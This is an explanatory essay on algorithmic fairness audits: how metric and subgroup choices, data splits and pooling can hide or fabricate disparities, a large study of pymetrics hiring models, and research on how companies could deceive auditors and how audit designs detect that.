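A tool that serves one group much worse than others may fail every fairness metric, and a rule that names the metric in advance stops the vendor from choosing one that the tool passes. But where the vendor can choose, a longer list of metrics makes it more likely that the tool passes at least one, and Meding and Hagendorff worked with a dozen from a single software package. The base rates are also open to dispute, because arrest records can reflect prejudice, just as managers' ratings can.

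### Searching for a result

Meding and Hagendorff call deliberately shopping for a favorable metric "fairness hacking", though they do not accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of bad faith. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. Either side of a dispute can do it, because a company usually hopes to find no significant gap and an accuser hopes to find one.

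One way to get a desired result is to keep the metric fixed and search over groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time whatever a person's attributes. The simulation contained no bias, but some attributes showed large gaps in error rates by chance. When an attribute splits the 100 people in half, a gap of 17 points or more occurs about once in 20 attributes. A critic who searched all 1,000 could therefore expect to find about 50 such gaps, and a defender could point to attributes with no gap.

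The usual protection is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, typically 5%, by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests on those 100 people, a gap would have to reach about 35 points to count as statistically significant.

Meding and Hagendorff then trained a model on real data from a US health survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, to predict how much health care people use. They checked 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points on three metrics. An interval that includes zero means chance could explain the gap.

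| Metric | Gap | Interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant if race is the only attribute tested. If race is tested alongside 133 other attributes, only the demographic parity gap remains significant after the correction (the paper's text gives the error rate instead, but its own intervals contradict that). The correction guards against false accusations, but it can also help a company, because a longer list of attributes can make a gap lose significance without any change in how either racial group is treated. An auditor should therefore ask why each attribute is on the list.

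The other way is to keep the group fixed and search over metrics. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 points between two groups, and three metrics still showed no bias. Suppose half of each group is suitable, and the algorithm accepts half of each group but is right about 90% of one and 20% of the other. The acceptance rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. The true positive rates are 90% and 20%, and the false positive rates are 10% and 80%. The second metric, average odds, is the mean of the differences between the groups' rates, +70 and −70 points, which is zero. The third metric compares the groups' base rates, which do not depend on the algorithm.

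On the health survey, four of twelve metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. For widowed people the split was two against ten. These counts seem to record only the direction of each gap, even where chance could explain it. The metrics also aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence, because some are near duplicates. The false positive rate and the true negative rate, for instance, always add up to 100%.

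### One model, one metric and 28 scores

A company can get very different scores without changing the metric. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology. The analyst lists the plausible choices, runs every combination and looks at the whole spread of results.

The researchers built models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the type of model and whether to group ages into bands, gave 61,440 combinations. They scored each model on equalized odds between racial groups, taking the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Scores range from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

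The scores covered the full range from 0 to 1 and were largely unrelated to how well the models predicted. The most influential choice was how to balance the data when splitting it into training and test sets, which few developers would connect with fairness. This choice explained 37.5% of the variation in scores, and its interaction with the cut-off for a positive prediction explained another 31.3%.

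Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and changed only the evaluation. An evaluator could compare white people with everyone else or compare every racial group separately, keep or drop the smallest groups, and use all the test data or one of six parts of it, such as San Francisco residents or US citizens. These choices give 28 ways to score a model. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

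Some of the worst scores are probably as misleading as the best ones, so these results don't show that nearly all the models were unfair. When the evaluator compares every racial group separately, the score is the largest gap between any two groups, and some groups were tiny. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a test sample contains two insured people from such a group and the model misses both, that group's true positive rate is zero and the score jumps towards 1. Combining all the minorities removes this noise, but it can also hide a model that treats one of them badly.

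Simson and colleagues studied only this task and do not claim that the same choices will matter most elsewhere. But they show that a single fairness score means little without a description of how it was calculated.

### Looking fair on one sample

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a related problem they call discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. A developer trains many models and keeps the one that looks fairest on the available data, but that model treats new people less evenly. The developer may have planned this or may have been unlucky. The researchers trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women, and repeated the training with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

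| Gap in percentage points | Average of ten divisions | Division that flatters logistic regression most |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

On average, logistic regression was about twice as uneven as the others, but a developer who ran only the division in the last column would have chosen it as the fairest of the four. Running all ten divisions and reporting only that one would have been misleading, even though the published figure was true.

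The researchers found a similar reversal in a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had a gap of 0.80 points on its best division. This example is weaker because the four models' average gaps were all between 8 and 9.3 points, so choosing the wrong model would have done little harm. The developer would still have badly understated the model's gap.

A model may also be used on a different population from the one it was tested on. Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage data from the county that contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the Boston county, at 1.02 points, but the support vector machine had the smallest in the rural area. When the researchers applied income models from California to Tennessee, the gap grew for all four.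 The model with the smallest gap in California, 3.26 points, had a gap of 11.48 in Tennessee. A firm that selects the data for its own audit could therefore choose a population for which its model has a small gap.

US discrimination law guards against chance findings, but mainly when someone alleges discrimination. Black and colleagues point out that courts expect plaintiffs to show that a disparity is substantial, statistically significant and caused by the policy they challenge. They argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should have to meet comparable standards. That seems right, because chance variation in a sample can hide a disparity as easily as create one.

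### Groups that hide their subgroups

Equal rates for men and women and equal rates for Black and white people do not guarantee equal rates for Black women. If an employer has 100 applicants in each of the four subgroups and accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else, the acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but zero for Black women.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
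|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can have perfect demographic parity by sex and by race while giving Black women and white men no chance of a job. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, where parity on each broad group hides disparity in their subgroups. It can happen without the employer intending it, because a learning algorithm set to equalize hiring rates by sex and by race is not required to equalize them across the four combinations of sex and race.

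Combining results from different jobs can hide disparities in much the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers might look like this.

| Recommended | Black applicants | White applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
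| Warehouse job | 640 of 800 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 0.90 |

The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, with a higher recommendation rate for Black applicants than for white applicants. But for the finance job, a Black applicant is half as likely as a white applicant to be recommended. Black applicants do well overall only because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get.

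Pooling can also make an even-handed tool look biased. If the tool recommended 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of finance applicants from each race, the same applicants would have pooled rates of 72% for one race and 48% for the other. The ratio would be 0.67, a clear failure.

### Four million job applications

The hiring company pymetrics is a real case of this kind. Job applicants played its online games, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. For the average position, the model recommended 58% of new applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. The company set out to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had published an analysis that found no difference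 large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When all the applications are pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes and agrees with the company's analysis.

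The researchers then examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. With that many tests, some positions would meet them by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, of which perhaps four are false alarms.

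| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column is higher than the one before it partly because a given disparity is easier to confirm when a position has many applicants. Counting people instead of applications gives an even higher figure, since 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

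Even moderate pooling hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, the only ratios below 0.8 were for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. In management, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.873, but five of the 34 positions showed adverse impact against them after the correction.

They also tested combinations of race and sex. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact against women as a whole, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Black men and Black women both fared badly, so this isn't the kind of gerrymandering in the four-cell example. Both shares are higher than the share for Black applicants as a whole, at least partly because the benchmark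 changes. The most favoured of many small groups usually has a higher rate than the most favoured of a few large ones.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count those applicants and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race. If the people who answered differ from those who did not, the ratios themselves could be wrong in either direction. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so for many positions the US rule is only a convenient benchmark. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. The results therefore do not establish that any employer broke the law. They also come from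 one vendor, whose games differ considerably from the more familiar screening of CVs.

The study also does not explain the disparities. Bana told Smith (2026), in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that it contains no causal evidence. She guessed that the games pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups, and added that the current employees pymetrics trained its models on were probably not very diverse. Stanford HAI's summary, which the researchers wrote themselves, goes too far when it says that the tools "increase racial bias", because nobody compared the models' recommendations with what the same employers would have done without them.

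### What the earlier audit could have found

Outside researchers had already audited pymetrics. The company funded their study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), and two of its eight authors had also worked on the company's pooled analysis. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the auditors inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact.

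That finding is compatible with the later one. If 10.6% of a vendor's models have adverse impact and an auditor picks seven at random, there is a 46% chance that none of the seven does. The findings could also differ because a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and then break it when different people apply, as Black and colleagues' experiments suggest. The audit may have been accurate about what it examined but offered little assurance about the hundreds of other models. Bana told Smith that people who read that a product has passed an audit tend to take the finding at face value.

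Testing each position separately still misses some harms. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions through pymetrics were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Some employers shared a model, so the same model could judge a person's second application. An impact ratio cannot reveal this, because it depends on how many members of a group a model rejects, not on whether they are the same people each time.

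It is hard to say how much of the repeated rejection is unfair, since weak applicants would do badly everywhere under any method. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms, in which rejections looked independent of one another. But that experiment used applications designed to be about equally attractive, which removes one of the main reasons for the same person to fail repeatedly.

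### What the remedies cost

Like Black and colleagues, Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers register their metric, groups and data, with reasons for each choice, before they see any results. This prevents metric shopping and stops a company from adding attributes to its list afterwards to weaken a finding about race. But it also makes an early mistake hard to correct. If the developer has registered separate comparisons by race and by sex and the harm falls on Black women, the registered tests will miss it. Meding and Hagendorff would allow further analyses as long as the report labels them exploratory, but a company can easily dismiss an exploratory finding from a small sample.

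Another remedy, recommended by Simson and colleagues, is to report the results for every combination of choices, so that readers can see whether a good score is typical or exceptional. Running all 28 evaluations of a finished model takes little computing power. When there are too many combinations of design choices to run them all, a sample can help. In their study, a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important design choices.

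Meding and Hagendorff are more doubtful about publishing every metric. Different metrics express different ideas of fairness, and a long list of contradictory results lets each reader pick a favourite. They would report only metrics that somebody can justify for the case at hand, although they accept that a full list can expose moral assumptions that a developer would otherwise leave unstated. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since a developer could name one main metric in advance, explain the choice, and publish the other results as secondary.

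A full report is least informative when the sample is small, because the spread of scores then mixes the effects of real choices with noise from tiny groups, as in the insurance study. Black and colleagues recommend averaging over several divisions of the data and calculating confidence intervals. Meding and Hagendorff noted in 2023 that no standard fairness package they knew of calculated such intervals by default. Averaging over ten divisions of the same 100 applicants removes the luck of a particular division, but the result is still based on only 100 applicants.

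Testing subgroups requires the most data. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 subgroups, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per subgroup. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact position by position, whereas official guidance for New York's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. But they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and the smallest of those tests had little statistical power. With 15 people in each of two groups and recommendation rates near 50%, a gap must reach about 36 percentage points to be significant on the usual test. An auditor needs nearly 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8 when the favoured group's rate is 58%.

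Correcting for many tests raises the requirement further. Among the pymetrics positions, the correction removed 54 of the 136 initial findings, and nobody can tell from these data which of the 54 were flukes. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can use them to decide where to investigate before it needs proof.

A compromise is to combine only positions that use the same model. Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact for each of their models and that employers should ask for the figures before buying. The pymetrics records cover about a third as many models (555) as positions, so the samples would be larger and no test would mix different selection rules. Some disparities could still disappear, because several employers with different applicants may use the same model.

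## What can an audit prove when the audited company wants to pass?

When an auditor finds a large gap between two groups, the gap is usually real, because a company has no reason to fake a bad result. A good result is weaker evidence. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor has to witness misconduct to prove it, but would have to test every possible input to prove there is none.

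Researchers who study dishonest companies describe an audit as a game between the auditor and the company. The auditor sees a model's decisions on a limited number of cases and wants to know the demographic parity gap among everyone the model is used on. The company wants to pass and keep a profitable model. Depending on the rules, the company may choose the data the auditor examines, give the auditor different answers from those customers get, or change the model after it gets a certificate.

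Volkswagen built cars that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and temporarily ran cleaner, so the test results were no guide to emissions on the road. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) use this case in *Fade to grey* to argue that audit research has too often assumed truthful answers. A company with a hiring model may find it easier to cheat than Volkswagen did, because regulators usually announce an audit of a model, or the company can easily spot it.

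### Data that the company chooses

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, first studied how a company could pass an audit by choosing which data to publish. In their scenario, a company publishes a sample of its past cases and decisions as evidence that it is fair. The sample can mislead even if every record in it is genuine.

Suppose an employer's model selects 60% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer gives an auditor the records of 100 men, of whom the model selected 56, and 100 women, of whom it selected 45. The ratio in this sample is 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule. Even someone who knew the true rates would not find these percentages suspicious, because the selection rate in a random sample of 100 people can easily be off by up to ten points. About one random sample in ten would reach 0.80, so the auditor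 also needs to know how many samples the employer drew before submitting this one. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, random samples rarely miss the true rates by more than three points, so the same percentages would look wrong to anyone who knew those rates.

A crude selection also distorts other characteristics of the sample. If the sample contains too many successful women, those women will probably look more experienced than female applicants in general, and an auditor who knows roughly what the applicants are like may notice. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a company can avoid this by choosing records that keep the sample's other characteristics close to those of the full dataset. In their experiments on Adult Income and the Florida reoffending data, such samples looked fair and were hard to tell from honest ones.

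They concluded that this kind of fraud is very difficult to detect in practice. But their proof covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. It provides little evidence about whether an investigator who uses several tests at once could detect the fraud.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied that investigator. In their version of the game, the auditor sees only the company's sample, but a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full dataset and check whether the sample represents it. They gave the authority seven tests. One is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the decisions within each group. The other six use three measures of how far a sample is from the full dataset:

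- The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how common each kind of record is, and reacts very strongly to records that do not occur in the full dataset at all.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how much the records would have to change to turn one dataset into the other.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the data.

Lafargue and colleagues applied each measure to people's groups and decisions alone, and again with all their characteristics included. The authority draws many random samples of the same size as the company's and measures each one's distance from the full dataset. It rejects the company's sample if its distance is outside the range that covers 95% of the random samples' distances.

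The researchers then used seven datasets to try eight methods of making a sample look fairer. They generated 100 samples for each setting and recorded the highest impact ratio among those that passed all seven tests. The table gives the best result from any method.

| Dataset | Ratio in the full dataset | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
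| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came near 0.8. The tests caught samples containing altered records more easily than samples made up of genuine ones. On three datasets, the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample from the methods that changed people's characteristics or swapped their recorded group or decision.

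The income and travel datasets were easy to disguise because their true ratios were already close to 0.8. The bank fraud dataset's true ratio was only 0.35, but about 1% of its records are frauds. A 10% sample of 2,000 records therefore contains about 20 frauds, and adding or removing a few can change the ratio substantially. Regulators should be especially careful with samples where the outcome is rare.

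These figures assume a company that knows the authority's tests in advance and submits its best attempt, so a less determined company would do worse. But Lafargue and colleagues tried only eight methods, and a better one might be more successful. The tests can also wrongly flag honest companies, because an honest sample has about a 5% chance of failing each test and the authority treats a single failure as manipulation. If the seven tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but probably still above 5%.

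If the authority has the full dataset, including the decisions, it can calculate the true impact ratio without the sample. The tests are still useful for establishing blame, since Lafargue and colleagues would hold a company liable for submitting a misleading sample as well as for having an unfair model. The tests do not help an auditor who has only the sample.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

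An auditor can avoid this problem by bringing her own cases, but she then relies on the company to run them through the model it really uses. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a company would have to falsify to pass. The minimum is

(true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group in the audit set),

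rounded up to a whole number. If the audit set contains 200 men and 200 women and the gap is one percentage point too large, the company has to change only two answers out of 400.

Suppose the employer's gap is 20 points and the auditor permits five. If the audit set has 200 men and 200 women, the employer must falsify 30 answers, or 7.5% of the total. If it has 360 men and 40 women, the employer must falsify only six, because each woman counts for 2.5 percentage points of the women's selection rate.

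*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes the worst case for the auditor, in which the company recognises every audit query, receives all of them before it has to answer any, and can use one model for its customers and another for the auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if the auditor has only the company's answers, she cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because an honest company with a fair model could have given exactly the same answers. The proof no longer applies once the auditor can compare the answers with decisions that real customers received.

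### A model that changes after the audit

Even if a company answers an auditor truthfully, it may start discriminating after the audit. Suppose a lender approves everyone, and an auditor checks 400 of its 800 female customers and finds that all 400 were approved. The lender then switches to a model that still approves those 400 women and every man but refuses the other 400 women. The gap between men's and women's approval rates has grown from zero to 50 percentage points, although every answer the auditor recorded is still correct.

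Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, introduced a standard that would rule this out. They assume that the company cannot change its answers on the audit set, since the auditor could ask again, but may change any others. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model the company could switch to under this rule has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. A random sample does not guarantee this. About 1/ε² queries per group, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate the current gap, or hundreds of queries for an error of five points, but the estimate applies only to the model the auditor tested.

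To do better, the auditor needs to know what type of model the company uses. Suppose a lender can use only an income cut-off, and the auditor learns that it refuses an applicant with €29,000 and approves one with €30,000. Those two answers determine almost every other decision, because the lender can't refuse someone with €40,000 without contradicting its answer about €30,000. The auditor can therefore learn more from two well-chosen queries than from hundreds of random ones.

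Yan and Zhang describe the best way to choose queries for any known type of model. At each step, the auditor picks the case that leaves the company the least room, assuming the company will give the least helpful answer. Nobody can do this calculation for models of realistic size, so they also designed a practical version, which needs somewhat more queries. Both versions rely on the company to declare its model type. Le Merrer and Tredan warn that each extra assumption of this kind makes an audit more efficient but gives the company something else to manipulate, unless someone has the legal power to check it.

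Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether choosing queries cleverly would still help with large modern models. They proved that it does not if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions whatever. In that case, the decision on one applicant reveals nothing about the decision on the next, however similar the two people are. If the auditor has tested a share a of one group and a share b of the other, the distance between the lowest and highest gaps the company could switch to is

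2 − (a + b).

A gap is positive if it favours one group and negative if it favours the other, so it can run from −1 to 1. If each of two groups has 1,000 people and 200 are tested in each, the distance between the lowest and highest gaps the company could produce is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. If the model selected half of the people tested in each group, the company could move the gap anywhere between an 80-percentage-point advantage for one group and the same advantage for the other. The distance depends on how many people are tested, not on which ones, so no method of choosing them can beat picking them at random.

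### How much can the gap grow?

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit, however well the auditor chooses her cases. Call the group that the company intends to favour A and the other group B. The company can widen the gap by accepting members of A whom it used to reject, or by rejecting members of B whom it used to accept. Let

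- N be the number of people in those two categories,
- B be the auditor's budget, meaning the number of cases she can test,
- s_max be the number of people in the larger group.

The auditor can block at most B of the N changes, because the company has to stand by its answers on the cases she tested. At least N − B changes remain possible. Each one moves a group's selection rate by one divided by the size of the group, which is at least 1/s_max. The company can therefore always increase the gap by at least

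(N − B) / s_max,

or by zero if B is larger than N.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members and the company selects half of each, so the gap in selection rates is zero. The company could accept the 500 rejected members of A and reject the 500 accepted members of B, so N = 1,000. If the auditor tests 400 people, the gap can still rise by (1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.6. The company could therefore select 80% of A and 20% of B after an audit of a fifth of the population found parity.

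That is the best the auditor could hope for, and she would achieve it only if all 400 of her cases were rejected members of A or accepted members of B, and she found them without querying anyone else. Her audit set would then be useless for measuring the current model, because it would show a selection rate of zero for A and 100% for B when the true rates are equal.

Verma and colleagues also examined auditors who have to measure the current gap accurately. If the auditor in this example must test equal numbers from each group and estimate the gap to within five points, the minimum increase rises from 0.6 to 0.79. The queries that best restrict future changes differ from those that best measure the current gap, and the auditor has a limited number of queries for both tasks.

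The figure of 0.6 also depends on the auditor knowing which group the company will favour. Verma and colleagues say that their bound is exact when the groups are equal in size, but that holds only if the company never favours the other group instead. Her strange audit leaves the company free to reject all of A and accept all of B, a gap of 1.0. The 2024 formula gives a safer figure. Whichever 400 cases she picks, the possible gaps span 1.6, so at least one end must be 0.8 or more from zero. To keep the gap within 0.1 of zero, she would have to test 1,800 of the 2,000 people.

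### Would a real company's gap grow this much?

The bound assumes a model that can change any decision without affecting any other, which ordinary models cannot do. Using data on students, German borrowers and the Florida defendants, Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression and neural network models that still agreed with an audit set. The gaps grew by much less than the theory allows. For logistic regression on the Florida data, testing about 50 people left very little room for manipulation, even when the auditor picked them at random. The neural networks were harder to constrain, as one would expect from a more flexible type of model.

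Godinot and colleagues found similar results in 2024 when they tested four kinds of model, using 10% of each dataset for the audit. On Adult Income, the most flexible tree-based models could reach almost any gap after the audit, but simple linear models could hardly change. On both Adult Income and the Florida data, the versions that predicted new cases best were also easy to audit. A company that only wants an accurate model will therefore tend to choose one that an auditor can check.

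A dishonest company could choose a more flexible type of model. In most of the experiments, this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Godinot and colleagues conclude that platforms may evade audits with little loss of accuracy. But that figure compares the most accurate model of the flexible type with the most accurate model overall. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the unfair model the company would switch to after the audit, which could be much lower.

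The bound assumes a company that wants the largest possible gap. In the example, a rise of 0.6 means reversing 600 of 2,000 decisions. Few employers would reject 300 people they wanted and accept 300 they did not just to widen a gap. More plausibly, a company would make its model fairer to pass the audit, lose some profit as a result, and go back to the old model afterwards. If the old model had a gap of 20 points, the gap would return to about 20 points, whatever the theoretical maximum. Neither paper estimates how often companies would want to do this.

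The calculation also treats the population as a fixed list of people, and the same number of tests rules out less when the list is longer. With two groups of 500,000, half of each selected and 400 people tested, the bound is 0.999, so the audit rules out almost nothing. The list also leaves out next year's applicants. Even a complete audit of the 2,000 people in the example would not restrict a perfectly flexible model's decisions about new people. With a simple scorecard, however, a few hundred answers may determine nearly every future decision too.

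The bound relies on the overly generous assumption that the company will answer every audit query truthfully and stand by those answers later. A company that prepares false answers for the auditor does not even need to change its model.

### Has a company been caught deceiving a fairness audit?

None of the research discussed here reports a company caught deceiving a fairness audit. The nearest documented case concerns scam advertising. Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026) carries a Reuters report based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It realised that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scams by searching its public ad library.

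Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. After a few months, they reported finding no scam advertisements on the last four days of the effort. Japan did not impose the verification rules, though the documents cannot show that the clean-up was the reason. Meta later added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere.

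According to Malay Mail, Meta deleted these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so the regulators' searches gave accurate results and some scams did disappear. But the searches no longer fairly represented what users saw. The lender in the earlier example did much the same when it kept approving the 400 women the auditor had checked. The Japanese searches, however, were an informal check for fraud and did not test for discrimination.

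Godinot and colleagues list other problems outside researchers have had with platforms. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and companies have delayed promised data or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. These incidents show how much outsiders depend on a company's cooperation, but they are not evidence that anyone hid discrimination.

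The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such deception is rare. An auditor who sees only the company's answers could not have detected it, and Meta's tactic came to light through internal documents. It is equally possible that few companies have had a strong enough reason to cheat.

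## Which audit designs make deception harder?

An auditor who has only the company's answers cannot tell a fair model from an unfair one made to look fair. To catch a lie, she needs information the company does not control, such as her own knowledge of the right answers or the decisions real customers received.

### Checking answers against what the auditor expects

An auditor usually knows something about a task before she asks any questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* calls this knowledge her prior and defines it as the set of models she could reasonably expect the company to use. In the paper's audit, she checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in that set. If they are fair but could not have come from such a model, she suspects that the company altered them.

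A prior gives no protection if the company knows it. At least one model in the set must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could find the company unfair without an audit. A company that knows the set can find a fair model in it and give that model's answers, which pass both checks. This applies to any prior the company can see, including a public dataset or the model type it declares to Yan and Zhang's auditor. According to the paper, this is also why an informed company can evade FRAUD-Detect.

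The paper therefore proposes that the auditor keep a private set of cases for which she has worked out the right answers herself. To audit a content filter, for example, she might collect posts that clearly ought to stay online. She limits the share of these cases that a company may get wrong and treats a company that exceeds the limit as dishonest. Because the company cannot see her right answers, it is safest altering as few of its own answers as possible.

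The employer with a 20-point gap had to falsify 30 of 400 answers to get the gap down to five points. Suppose its real model is wrong about 60 of the 400 people, or 15%. If every falsified answer adds an error, the total rises to 90, or 22.5%. An error limit of 20% would expose the employer, but a limit of 25% would not. The auditor can't set the limit very low, because she would then accuse honest companies whose models are inaccurate.

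A falsified answer may also be correct. If the employer's model rejects capable women, telling the auditor that it accepts them makes the answers more accurate. The paper proves that the check cannot detect a company that alters as few answers as possible if the right answers show no gap between the groups. This weakness is serious because an employer that rejects equally qualified women, the clearest case of discrimination, can pass by reporting the decisions it should have made. The check works better when the right answers differ between groups, because the company must then give some wrong answers to report equal rates.

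The researchers tested the method on predicting who had a job from Minnesota census records and on recognising attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. With no limit on errors, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiling, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero. In the other three set-ups, one using a different photo attribute and two using employment models, a company could still hide some unfairness however large the audit was.

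Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the limit can be strict. Predicting who will repay a loan or do a job well is more like predicting employment, so a regulator should expect the weaker result.

### Comparing the audit with ordinary use

Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road. An auditor can check a model in a similar way by comparing the answers she gets with the decisions ordinary users receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor queries the company's audit interface and collects decisions from the public service for some of the same cases. If she can compare the two sources without error, a single disagreement shows that the company gives her different answers than it gives the public.

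An auditor who compares a company's audit interface with its public site can rarely match the two perfectly. A recruitment site might accept only a CV from applicants, while its audit interface has a separate field for sex. The auditor then has to infer each applicant's sex from the CV. One paper uses a rule based on the last letter of French first names, which is right 94.2% of the time. In 127 cross-checks of an honest company, the auditor should expect about seven mismatches from errors in the rule. If she treats 13 or more as evidence of manipulation, she will wrongly accuse an honest company less than 5% of the time. A company that falsified 6% of the answers would produce about 14 mismatches on average.

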